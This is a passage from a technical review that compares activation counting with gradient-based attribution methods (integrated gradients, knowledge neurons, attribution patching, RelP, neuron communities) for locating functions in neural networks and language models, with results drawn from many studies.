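They also found that the choice of target could reverse a ranking. They trained a network with two hidden neurons on a rule with one exception. One neuron handled the rule, which covered 15 of the 16 possible inputs, and the other handled the exception. When they measured error as the absolute difference between the output and the correct answer, the rule neuron scored 1.49 and the exception neuron 0.17. When they used the squared difference, the exception neuron ranked first, with 0.033 against 0.029.

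The squared difference caused this because its slope shrinks to zero as the output approaches the correct answer. The network learned the exception last, so its error on the other inputs was already tiny and those inputs barely counted. The slope of the absolute difference stays the same size however small the error is.

Lee and colleagues multiplied each weight in an untrained network by a gate. They warn that the derivative with respect to the gate is not the same as the derivative with respect to the weight. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) uses their score to find parts of image classifiers and writes it as the absolute value of the weight times its gradient.

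In one experiment, researchers removed the lowest-scoring weights from an untrained network in a single step, then trained the rest. The network, which recognised handwritten digits, had an error rate of 1.7 per cent with all 267,000 weights, 1.6 per cent with 95 per cent of them removed, and 2.4 per cent with 98 per cent removed. These results show that the score can find connections worth training, but not that it can locate functions, because an untrained network has none.

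Lee and colleagues also tried to show that the surviving connections made sense. They computed the scores from images of a single digit and plotted which pixels still had connections. The plots looked like the digit, but much of the resemblance could come from activity alone. By the same rule as before, the gradient for a first-layer weight is the pixel's value times another derivative. The images have black backgrounds, so unless preprocessing shifts the pixel values, connections from background pixels score zero however the network processes them.

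Michel and colleagues applied the gate score to two trained language models. One was a model that translates English into French, and the other was BERT, an early model that fills in missing words, which they had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They first removed heads one at a time. In the part of the translation model that processes the English sentence, removing a head made a statistically significant difference to translation quality for only 8 of the 96 heads, and in four of those eight cases the quality improved.

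They then removed heads across the whole model, starting with the lowest gate scores. The translation model could lose 20 per cent of its heads and BERT 40 per cent without a noticeable effect, but both got much worse beyond that. Ranking heads by gate score gave better results than ranking them by the measured effect of removing each one, even though the gate score is only an estimate of that effect. This is probably because most single removals changed translation quality so little that their order was largely noise.

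The sharp decline shows that heads with low individual scores aren't necessarily safe to remove together. If two heads do the same job, removing either one may change little, but removing both destroys the ability. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) points out that removing any head changes the gradients for the remaining heads, so the old scores may be misleading. Its procedure recomputes the scores after each removal, as Mozer and Smolensky's did.

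Removing the lowest-scoring heads is also the wrong test for localisation, because it shows which heads a model doesn't need. *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning* (2023) uses the same score but computes it separately for each task and removes the highest-scoring heads. If the score has found heads that specialise in a task, removing them should harm performance on that task more than on the others.

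### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures the slope at the network's present state, which can be zero even for something that affects the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2, the gradient and x times the gradient are both zero, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

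Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the way from a baseline to the actual input. For an input x with baseline x′, the score of the i-th feature is

IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x(i) dα, with each gradient taken at x′ + α(x − x′)

Here F is the network's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In the example with the flat section, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. Its average is 0.5, and 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the full change in the output.

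Researchers approximate the integral with evenly spaced points. For the earlier component, with an activation of 2 and a target of a², the average slope over 20 points is 2.1, which gives a score of 4.2. The true effect of removal is 4, and the plain gate sensitivity was 8. Sundararajan and colleagues say that the approximation usually needs 20 to 300 gradient computations, whereas plain gate sensitivity needs one.

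The scores for all features add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. Completeness does not determine how to divide this difference among features that act together. In their example, a network outputs the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assign the entire output to the first number because it is the smaller one at every point on the path. Another method, which changes one feature at a time and averages over every possible order, gives each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

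They also argued that their method is the only one of its kind to satisfy certain reasonable conditions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later papers found counterexamples to claims of uniqueness, and proves uniqueness under four other sets of conditions. The mathematical case for the method therefore now depends on which conditions a researcher finds convincing.

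### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, used integrated gradients to look for the neurons that store individual facts in BERT. They gave the model sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and measured how the probability of the correct answer changed with the activation of each neuron in the feed-forward blocks. For each neuron, they averaged the gradient of that probability over 20 steps as they raised the activation from zero to its normal value, then multiplied the average by that value.

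A neuron might score highly because of a sentence's wording or grammar rather than the fact it expresses. To remove such neurons, Dai and colleagues used about nine differently worded sentences per fact on average, or about 253,000 sentences for 27,738 facts. For each sentence, they kept neurons that scored more than a fifth of the highest score. They then kept only the neurons that passed for most of a fact's sentences. They first required 70 per cent, then adjusted that share until facts had an average of two to five neurons.

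For comparison, they ran the same procedure with each neuron's activation as its score.

| Measure | Neurons chosen by integrated gradients | Neurons chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Neurons shared by two facts of the same type | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Neurons shared by two facts of different types | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the probability of the correct answer, activations set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
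| Change in the probability of the correct answer, activations doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |
| Average activation on web text about the fact | 0.485 | 2.472 |
| Average activation on random text | −0.018 | 2.244 |

The neurons chosen by gradient score had a much greater effect on the answer and also activated more selectively. The two neurons for Dublin being the capital of Ireland had an average activation of 5.77 on a sentence stating that fact and −0.30 on one that only called Dublin a famed city.

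Dai and colleagues also edited the model by choosing 20 neurons for each of four types of fact and setting those neurons' output weights to zero. Doing this to the neurons for places of birth roughly doubled the model's perplexity on those facts and raised its perplexity on other types of fact by about 1 per cent. In another experiment, they altered the output weights of about four neurons to replace one fact with another. The new answer became the model's top prediction 34.4 per cent of the time, but never did when they altered random neurons.

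The comparison with activation is weaker evidence against counting than it seems, because the alternative score was activation magnitude on sentences about one fact, without a contrast. The last two rows of the table show that this score mainly selected neurons that are highly active on any text. Checking several wordings could not remove these neurons, because they are active for every wording. A frequency score that compared sentences about Dublin with sentences about other cities would have been a stronger alternative.

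The experiment that sets activations to zero also comes close to testing the score against itself. The formula, as Dai and colleagues write it, changes one neuron at a time, so adding up the slope between zero and the normal activation gives exactly the change in probability from removing that neuron. One extra forward pass per neuron would have given the same answer as 20 gradients. Removing neurons with high scores should therefore lower the probability. The results for doubling activations and for the web text are more independent, since the score doesn't guarantee either.

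Their reported running time suggests they didn't follow the formula literally. BERT has 36,864 of these neurons. With 20 steps and nine sentences per fact, treating each neuron separately would take about 6.6 million gradient computations per fact, yet they report an average of 13.3 seconds. They probably scaled many neurons together and computed all the gradients at once. If so, each score is a neuron's share of a joint effect, which can differ from the effect of removing that neuron alone.

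### Extension to larger models

BERT fills in single missing words, whereas most current language models write longer answers one token at a time and use gated feed-forward blocks. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, adapted the method to Llama-2-7B. They turned questions into multiple choice and used the letter of the correct option as the target, so a long answer needed only one token. They varied the wording and shuffled the options so that the right answer didn't always have the same letter.

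In a gated block, a neuron's output is the product of two numbers, and a researcher can take the gradient with respect to either. Chen and colleagues report better results with the number that doesn't pass through SiLU. Under their formula, both choices should give the same score, because halving either number halves the neuron's output. The difference probably comes from an implementation detail.

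They tested the method on 552 questions in six school subjects and 600 questions in six languages. They raised or suppressed the selected neurons, then divided the average change in the correct answer's probability on the related question by the change on unrelated questions. A ratio of 1 means the neurons affected related and unrelated questions equally.

| Method | School subjects, raised | School subjects, suppressed | Languages, raised | Languages, suppressed |
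|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Adapted knowledge-neuron score | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.7 | 1.8 |
| Full method without the discount | 2.5 | 1.1 | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| Full method without removing common neurons | 2.8 | 1.8 | 10.4 | 8.5 |
| Full method | 4.4 | 5.6 | 41.2 | 36.0 |

Besides computing the gradient score, the full method discounts neurons that score highly on many questions and removes the "common neurons" that appear most often. Many of these common neurons promote option letters or words such as "and" and "the".

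On school subjects, the adapted knowledge-neuron score did no better than activation because its target was the probability of the answer letter. A neuron that raises the probability of the letter B affects the answer to a chemistry question, but also to every other question where B is correct. The gradient measured this effect correctly, even though the effect had nothing to do with chemistry. Gradient scores therefore need a contrast as much as frequency scores do. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025), a study of a model that handles images and text, similarly concludes that observing differences in activation is crucial for finding neurons tied to specific knowledge.

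The ratios in the last row are high, but they don't show how large the changes were. A method can get a high ratio with a modest effect on the related question and almost none on the others.

### Costs and the choice of target

Michel and colleagues note that computing a plain gate score is no slower than training on the same data. Integrated gradients with 20 steps need about 20 times as much computation. Scoring many components together this way is still practical, but it saves less computation over direct removal when there are only a few hundred candidates, such as the heads of a small model.

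The choice of target is harder to settle because the standard loss for language models, the negative log probability of the correct token, has a milder form of the problem that Mozer and Smolensky found with squared error. The slope of this loss with respect to the model's raw score for the correct token has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. The magnitude is 0.5 when p is 0.5 but only 0.01 when p is 0.99. Inputs on which p is low can therefore dominate an average over many inputs, and the components behind the model's most reliable answers may get low scores.

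Using probability instead of log probability can also change the ranking of components, because the slope of a probability p is p times the slope of its logarithm. Suppose one component has a gate sensitivity of 1 for the log probability on an input where p is 0.9, and another has a sensitivity of 2 on an input where p is 0.1. The second component ranks higher for the log probability, but the sensitivities for the probability itself are 0.9 and 0.2, so the first component ranks higher.

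The probability and the log probability are both valid targets. The probability shows which components most affect how often the model gives an answer, while the log probability also picks up components that make an unlikely answer more likely. A researcher who studies a choice between two answers, such as "is" and "are", can use the gap between the model's raw scores for them, as Han and colleagues did. The slope of that gap doesn't shrink just because the model is confident, but the gap can't be used for a broad ability such as writing Welsh, which has no such pair of answers.

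### Checking gradient rankings by intervention

In their survey of methods for locating functions in language models, Zhang and colleagues say that researchers typically follow a gradient ranking with ablation or a similar intervention. A high score doesn't prove that the behaviour depends on a component, because later layers may offset its contribution. A first-order estimate of the effect of removing a component completely can also be wrong.

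Reed and Marks raised the same concern about pruning methods based on second derivatives, because deleting a weight is often not a small change. In a small network they tested, low scores predicted the actual increase in error reasonably well at first. After they removed some weights, the predictions became less accurate, even when they retrained the network and recomputed the scores. Removing some low-scoring weights then increased the error more than removing higher-scoring ones.

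Combining gradients with removal is practical because each method makes up for a weakness of the other. For a model with two million neurons, a researcher can use gradients to choose the top 1,000 and then remove each of those separately, which takes 1,000 forward passes per input instead of two million. The removals reveal which components had gradient scores that were too high. An important component can also score too low to be shortlisted, for example because it is on a flat section of the target. Removing a random sample of the low-scoring components gives an estimate of how many were missed this way.

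## The case for using activity and sensitivity together

A third view is that a component matters to a behaviour if it responds to the difference that defines the behaviour and later layers use that response. Counting activations tests only whether the component responds, and a gradient tests only whether the response would have an effect. Researchers who hold this view usually multiply a measure of activity by a gradient.

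### Frequency as one factor of influence

The activation-times-gradient score is already a product of this kind, and activation frequency is one of its factors. Take the absolute value of the score on each input and average it over all inputs. If the component outputs exactly zero when it is inactive, its score on those inputs is zero too, so only the active inputs contribute:

mean absolute score = activation frequency × mean absolute score when active

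The left-hand side estimates the component's expected influence, and the last factor is its conditional influence. In the example with three components, B is active on 5 of 100 inputs. On each of these, its activation is 2 and its gradient is 3, so its conditional influence is 6 and its expected influence is 0.05 × 6 = 0.30. A's expected influence is 0.90 × 0.1 = 0.09. Both expected influences equal the true effects of removing the components.

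The formula is exact for ReLU neurons and for most learned features. It is only approximate for neurons that use SiLU or GELU, because an "inactive" neuron still has a small output. For these neurons, the full formula has a second term, the share of inactive inputs times the mean absolute score on them. Suppose B's activation were −0.1 instead of 0 on its other 95 inputs. Each of those inputs would have an absolute score of 0.3, and together they would add 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.285 to the average. Almost half of B's expected influence would then come from inputs counted as inactive.

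A count therefore ranks components correctly when their conditional influence varies little, or when the components that are active more often also have more influence when active. Otherwise, the correct order depends on how the ratio of their activity compares with the ratio of their conditional influence. A is active 18 times as often as B, so the count would have ranked them correctly if B's conditional influence had been less than 18 times A's, but it is 60 times as large. It is an empirical question whether conditional influence varies this much in real language models, for single neurons or for communities of them.

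### Attribution patching

Expected influence still needs a contrast, because a neuron that is active on every input can have a high score for every behaviour. Attribution patching builds the contrast into the product. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced it as a fast approximation to activation patching, the copying of one component's activation between paired runs. For two prompts that differ in one respect, the score is

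(a₁ − a₂) × ∂T/∂a

where a₁ and a₂ are the component's activations on the two prompts, and the gradient comes from one of them. This is the gate sensitivity with the other prompt's activation, instead of zero, as the baseline.

This example uses the prompts "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table". The target is the model's raw score for "are" minus its raw score for "is". The table gives invented figures for four neurons, with the gradient computed on the "keys" prompt.

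| Neuron | Activation, "keys" | Activation, "key" | Gradient | Activation times gradient, "keys" | Attribution patching score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural detector | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Unused plural detector | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always active | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Singular detector | 0.1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.05 | 0.7 |

The first neuron's score means that giving it the activation it has for "key" would reduce the model's preference for "are" by about 0.9. The always-active neuron has the largest activation-times-gradient score, but its score here is zero because its activation is the same on both prompts. The singular detector is almost inactive on the "keys" prompt, so a count over plural sentences would miss it. But its inactivity is part of why the model prefers "are", and the score reflects this because the change in activation and the gradient are both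 negative, which makes their product positive.

Attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are. Nanda estimates that for GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads, using it to score every head at every token of a 100-token prompt is about 30,000 times faster than patching each head-token pair separately.

The choice of prompts limits which functions the score can locate. Both sentences about keys need a verb next, so a neuron that detects this has the same activation on both and scores zero, even though the model couldn't complete either sentence without it. The high-scoring neurons determine whether the model outputs "is" or "are", which is a narrower function than producing a grammatical sentence.

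Nanda found that the approximation works decently for small activations, such as the output of one head, but badly for large ones, such as a token's entire list of numbers. He recommends using it to generate hypotheses that researchers then test by actual patching. Syed, Rager and Conmy applied the same approximation to the connections between components in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, and found that it identified the important connections better than existing methods based on actual patching.

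### Relevance patching

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the difference in activations but replaces the gradient. Its method, relevance patching (RelP), borrows from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that divides a network's output among the components that contributed to it, working backward one layer at a time. RelP leaves the forward pass unchanged but treats some quantities that depend on the input as constants in the backward pass.

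SiLU is the simplest example. It multiplies its input x by σ(x), a number between 0 and 1 that depends on x. At x = −2, σ(x) is 0.12, SiLU returns −0.24, and its true slope is −0.09. Input times gradient therefore gives +0.18, which has the wrong sign. RelP holds σ(x) fixed at 0.12 and uses it as the slope, which gives exactly SiLU's output, −0.24. The slope of 0.12 is also SiLU's average slope between 0 and −2, so for this one step RelP gives the same answer as integrated gradients without the repeated computation.

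RelP makes a similar change to normalisation, the step in which a layer divides a token's numbers by a measure of their overall size. It holds the divisor constant. In gated feed-forward blocks, which multiply two numbers that both depend on the input, RelP halves the gradient because the ordinary gradient counts the whole product once for each factor. In the earlier example of a target equal to a², the gate sensitivity at a = 2 is 8, twice the true effect of removal, which is 4.

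These changes do not guarantee a better estimate of patching, because the quantities that RelP holds constant change in the real model. For example, some versions also hold attention weights constant, so they miss any effect a neuron has by changing which tokens a head attends to.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the method on 100 pairs of prompts such as "After John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a book to", where the second prompt swaps the giver and the receiver. They ran eight models and calculated the correlation between each method's scores and the measured effects of patching. Four of the models show the range of results:

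| Model | Feed-forward outputs, attribution patching | Feed-forward outputs, RelP | Attention outputs, attribution patching | Attention outputs, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 |

RelP had the higher correlation in 23 of 24 comparisons, including a third set of tests on each token's full list of numbers. It did worst on Qwen2 7B, the largest model tested, which is a concern because many current models are far larger. The tests scored the outputs of whole blocks, so they don't show how well RelP estimates the effect of a single neuron.

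### Subject-verb agreement with about 100 neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied RelP to individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 of them. They used four types of sentence in which a singular or plural noun determines the verb's form, including some with another noun in between, such as "The secretaries near the cars". For each type, they scored the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the highest-scoring ones on 40 new pairs. The target was the difference between the model's raw scores for the singular and plural forms of the verb.

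The researchers tested each set of neurons in two ways. They first kept the set and replaced every other neuron's activation with its average, to see whether the set was enough to preserve the gap. Then they replaced only the set's activations, to see whether this eliminated the gap. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests. They counted a neuron separately at each token, so the number of distinct neurons may be smaller. All the candidates were feed-forward neurons, however, so the attention heads, which carry information from the noun to the end of the sentence, stayed intact.

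Integrated gradients needed more neurons than RelP to reach the same performance, and ten backward passes instead of one. Arora and colleagues also scored connections between heads and whole feed-forward blocks on a public benchmark. RelP's average error there was 0.08, compared with 0.10 and 0.16 for two versions of integrated gradients and 0.74 for a random choice. Ordinary attribution patching, a simpler method than RelP, also averaged 0.08.

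The positions of the important neurons fit the view that a component has to respond to the difference and pass it on. Among 500 neurons chosen with integrated gradients for sentences like the one about the secretaries, those that mattered at the first noun were generally in the middle layers and responded to whether the noun was plural. One of them is active on plural nouns in both English and Russian. At the last token before the verb, the important neurons were mostly in the final layers and responded to the verb's form.

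Arora and colleagues also scored neurons against a baseline of zero instead of a comparison sentence. This still produced small sets of neurons for subject-verb agreement. On other tasks, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the same 12 neurons appeared in every dataset and at many tokens. These neurons are always active, and the researchers removed them by hand because they seemed to carry no information about the task. A neuron with an activation frequency of 1 can rank highly with only a modest conditional influence. A comparison prompt would remove any of the 12 whose activation did not depend on the difference between the prompts.

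### Neurons for different cognitive tasks

Han and colleagues used ordinary attribution patching to investigate whether language models use different neurons for different kinds of thinking. They assembled 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. A physical task might be to judge whether an object floats or sinks, and a social task might be to judge how someone feels after winning or losing a competition. They scored the neurons of six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, and selected the highest-scoring 0.1 per cent for each task.

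Two tasks in the same domain had an average overlap of 12.9 per cent, measured as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either. For tasks in different domains, the average was 3.0 per cent. Even within a domain, most of the top neurons differ from task to task, because two tasks with a 12.9 per cent overlap share a little under a quarter of each list. The gap narrows when the lists include the top 5 per cent of neurons, with overlaps of 14.1 per cent within a domain and 10.2 per cent between domains.

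Han and colleagues then intervened on the neurons they had found for one task during another task. They replaced the neurons' activations with those from the alternative version of the second task, which has a different correct answer. On average, this reduced accuracy by 25.9 per cent when the tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 per cent when they came from different domains.

| Domain of the neurons | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
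|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The difference was statistically significant in every domain except social reasoning. Much of the damage came from giving the model evidence for the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, setting the neurons to their average activations instead reduced the drop within language from 19.6 to 6.2 per cent and the drop within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 1.8 per cent. The drops remained larger within domains than across them.

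Tasks in the same domain share vocabulary, which could produce overlap without any shared reasoning. To check this, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by prompt similarity. These groups matched the four domains much less closely than groups based on neurons did. They also ran the analysis on GPT-2, which can do the language tasks but not the reasoning ones. Grouping the tasks by its neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning.

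Their checks on prompts don't rule out that the neurons reflect the kind of answer. For example, most arithmetic tasks have numeric answers, and the researchers calculated the scores only at the last token before the answer. Some of the "formal reasoning" neurons may therefore help to write numbers, just as some neurons in the study by Chen and colleagues promoted option letters. The GPT-2 result is some evidence against this, since GPT-2 presumably has neurons for writing numbers too. Scoring only the last token also excludes neurons that act earlier in the prompt, like those that respond to the plural noun in Llama.

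Neither study compared its scores with activity alone, so neither shows how much the gradient adds. Han and colleagues cite a 2025 study by AlKhamissi and colleagues that selected neurons by contrasting their activations. Removing those neurons impaired performance on language tasks, but the approach gave mixed results for reasoning. These results are consistent with the gradient being useful, although the two studies used different tasks and comparisons.

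### Dependence on the target and on local slopes

Critics can object that multiplying activity by a gradient brings back the gradient's weaknesses, including its dependence on a target the researcher chooses. Suppose a neuron is active only after plural nouns and raises the model's raw scores for "are" and "is" equally. Its combined score is zero if the target is the difference between those raw scores, but above zero if the target is the log probability of "are". A count of how often the neuron is active would be the same for both targets.

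Actual patching has this problem too, because its effect must be measured on a chosen output. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) examines how results vary with the output measure and the choice of corrupted prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) also discusses pitfalls in choosing the measure. The need to choose a target is therefore a reason to state exactly which behaviour a score concerns, but it doesn't make counting preferable.

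Relying on local slopes is a more serious weakness, because the score can miss a component that a count would find. Suppose two neurons each have an activation of 1 for "keys" and 0 for "key", and the target is their sum, capped at 1. On the "keys" prompt the sum is 2, so a small change in either neuron has no effect and both score zero. On the "key" prompt the sum is 0, the slope is 1, and both score 1. Each result is correct for patching one neuron into that run. But replacing both neurons in the "keys" run lowers the target from 1 to 0, even though both scored zero on that prompt. A contrast in activation frequency finds both neurons whichever prompt the researcher starts from.

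Nanda acknowledges that attribution patching holds everything else fixed and is badly suited to studying components that interact. Taking the gradient separately on each prompt would reveal the two neurons in this example, but some omissions have other causes. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identify two kinds of failure that lead attribution patching to overlook important components.

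Scores that compare two prompts also suit only some behaviours. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues note that their tests used ready-made prompt pairs with single-token answers, and that the method has yet to be extended to free-form writing. For a broad ability such as writing Welsh, a researcher can instead calculate the activation-times-gradient score for the loss on Welsh text and subtract the score for English text. This reflects both activity and sensitivity, but the two sets of text must be well matched in subject matter.

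## Are the most active components the most influential?

Counting how often components activate would rank them correctly by influence if each had about the same effect on the output whenever it was active. Researchers can test how close real networks come to this by ranking the same components by activity and by a gradient score, then removing components to see which ranking better predicts the effect of removal. Most of these tests measured activity by activation magnitude, so they give only indirect evidence about frequency. The clearest test of activation frequency dates from 2016 and used image classifiers.

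### Activation frequency and the measured cost of removal

Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, wanted a low-compute way to choose which filters to delete. To get a ranking against which to judge candidate methods, they first fine-tuned VGG-16, which has 4,224 filters, to distinguish 200 bird species. Then they removed one filter at a time, ran the training images through the network, and ranked the filters by the absolute change in the loss.

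One candidate was the measure Hu and colleagues had proposed, which amounts to the share of a filter's outputs that are above zero. Another was the filter's mean activation. A third, called the Taylor criterion, was a form of the activation-times-gradient score. For each image, it multiplies each of the filter's outputs by the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, averages the products over all positions in the image, and takes the absolute value. It then averages these values over images.

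The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the filters' measured influence, comparing filters only within each layer. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. AlexNet is an older and smaller classifier than VGG-16.

| Network and images | Activation frequency | Mean activation | Activation times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, flowers | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
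| AlexNet, birds | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| VGG-16, flowers | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| VGG-16, birds | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.58 |

Frequency had the lowest correlation of the three in every row. In the first four rows, the network had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and then adapted to a narrower task. Some of its filters may have contributed little to the new task, in which case low activity would be a fair sign of low importance. In the last row, AlexNet was still doing its original task, and neither measure of activity correlated much with the effect of removing a filter.

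Frequency looked better when Molchanov and colleagues ranked the filters of all layers together. On VGG-16 with flowers, its correlation was 0.61, compared with 0.02 for activation times gradient. This is probably partly because their gradient score averages over positions, whereas the derivative with respect to a gate on the whole filter is the sum over positions. With the usual image size, a filter in the first layer of VGG-16 has 50,176 positions and one in the last convolutional layer has 196, so averaging shrinks a first-layer score 256 times as much. Frequency doesn't have this problem because it is always a share between 0 and 1.

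Rescaling the scores within each layer removes the distortion. After this step, activation times gradient had the higher correlation in all five cases, although the gap on VGG-16 with flowers was small (0.70 against 0.61).

Among the tenth of filters with the lowest activation-times-gradient scores, the score depended much more on activation than on the gradient, which supports using activity in pruning. But when Molchanov and colleagues added mean activation to this score as a separate term, the correlation hardly improved, as expected, because the score already includes activation.

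The experiment covered each network's whole task and did not compare different kinds of input. It is therefore evidence against ranking components by overall frequency, but it doesn't test scores such as LAPE, which compare a component's frequency across kinds of input.

The later paper *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?* (2024) questions whether Taylor scores are useful even for pruning. It compared the scores of deleted parameters with the network's test accuracy after retraining. A useful score should have a clearly negative correlation with accuracy, but the correlation for Taylor scores was 0.046. Using weight size as the score gave −0.006. The paper treats the signs as evidence for weight size and against Taylor scores, but neither correlation differs significantly from zero. Accuracy after retraining is also weak evidence of what the original network used.

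### Groups of neurons that influence the same predictions

The most extensive comparison in a language model is in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, by Shilov, Fel and colleagues. They first looked for groups of neurons that repeatedly influence the same predictions, then asked what each group does, whereas most researchers choose a behaviour and look for the neurons behind it.

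They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts from web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. For each prompt, they used the log probability of the model's most likely next token as the target. They scored every feed-forward neuron at the last token of the prompt by the absolute value of its activation times the gradient, and kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer.

Next, they counted the prompts on which both neurons in a pair were in the top five. The raw count can be misleading because neurons that are often in the top five can share many prompts by chance. Two neurons that are each in the top five on 1 per cent of the prompts, or 100,000 of them, would share about 1,000 by chance. Two neurons that are each in the top five on only 1,000 prompts would share 0.1 on average, so sharing five would be remarkable. Shilov and colleagues therefore linked two neurons only if they shared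 at least five prompts and the count was at least eight standard deviations above the chance level.

A standard algorithm then divided the linked neurons into tightly connected groups, which they call communities. They ran it at six settings, from coarse to fine, and kept groups of up to 128 neurons. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons, meaning those in the top five for influence on more than a fifth of the prompts. This method therefore also involves counting, but they counted how often a neuron was among the most influential, not how often it was active.

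Influence on individual prompts does not prove that a group works as a unit, so they tested the groups by removal on another ten million prompts. They measured the change in the model's prediction by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the probabilities of all possible next tokens stay the same and grows as they move apart. A group explains a prompt if it passes three tests within the same set of layers:

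- Removing the group changes the prediction substantially, with a divergence of at least 0.7.
- Removing all the feed-forward neurons in those layers, except the always-on ones, also gives a divergence of at least 0.7.
- Removing all of them except the group and the always-on neurons leaves the prediction nearly the same, with a divergence of at most 0.2.

The test that removes whole layers is needed because some layers hardly matter to some predictions. In those layers, the model would do equally well with any group or none, so every group would seem to be enough.

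One group consists of six neurons in six layers that make the model choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". The model normally continues "Diagnostic services play an" with "essential", but without the six neurons its top choice is "crucial". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing the group gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping the group and four always-on neurons while removing the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers gave a median of 0.053. The six neurons partly duplicate one another, so the result applies only to the group as a whole.

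Other groups choose between "is" and "are" after "there", close brackets, copy a file name from earlier in the prompt, or multiply. At one setting of the algorithm, a language model sorted the groups by function and put 42 per cent under common phrases such as "each other" and less than 4 per cent under retrieval and computation. The method therefore mostly finds small, frequent patterns in text.

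In total, the groups explained 10.3 per cent of the test prompts in at least one layer, 8.7 per cent in at least four, and 3.3 per cent in at least twelve. The first figure uses a lenient criterion, since a prompt counts even if the group accounts for the contribution of only one of the model's 32 layers.

Shilov and colleagues also checked their score against neurons that other researchers had found by a different route. Feucht and colleagues had identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of the same model that carry out addition, including in questions about hours, months and weekdays. They had first found the directions in the layer's output that control the answer, then selected neurons whose output weights point along them. On 256 prompts of each kind, the 40 neurons in that layer with the highest average activation-times-gradient scores included the following numbers of the known ones:

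| Kind of question | Known neurons | Found in the top 40 | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 28 | 17 | 60.7% |
| Hours | 26 | 20 | 76.9% |
| Months | 16 | 13 | 81.3% |
| Weekdays | 15 | 14 | 93.3% |

The layer has 14,336 neurons, so 40 chosen at random would include fewer than 0.1 of the 28 on average. The score clearly finds relevant neurons, but this check can't show that the gradient was needed, because it includes no activity score for comparison.

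### Activity, gradients and both in the same procedure

To make that comparison, Shilov and colleagues repeated the whole procedure in a separate experiment on a million prompts, using eight different neuron scores and the same removal tests. They also tested shuffled groups, made by randomly exchanging neurons between groups within each layer. The table shows the share of about 852,000 prompts explained by the first 10,000 groups from each version.

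| Score used to choose neurons | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation times gradient, model's top prediction | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation times gradient, same target | 9.04% |
| Activation times gradient, actual next token in the text | 8.88% |
| Activation times gradient, gap between the top two predictions | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone, model's top prediction | 6.31% |
| Shuffled groups | 2.91% |
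| Activation times size of the output weights | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |

Multiplying activation by the gradient explained more than three times as many prompts as activation alone, and more than 1.5 times as many as the gradient alone. Changing the target made much less difference than leaving out either factor.

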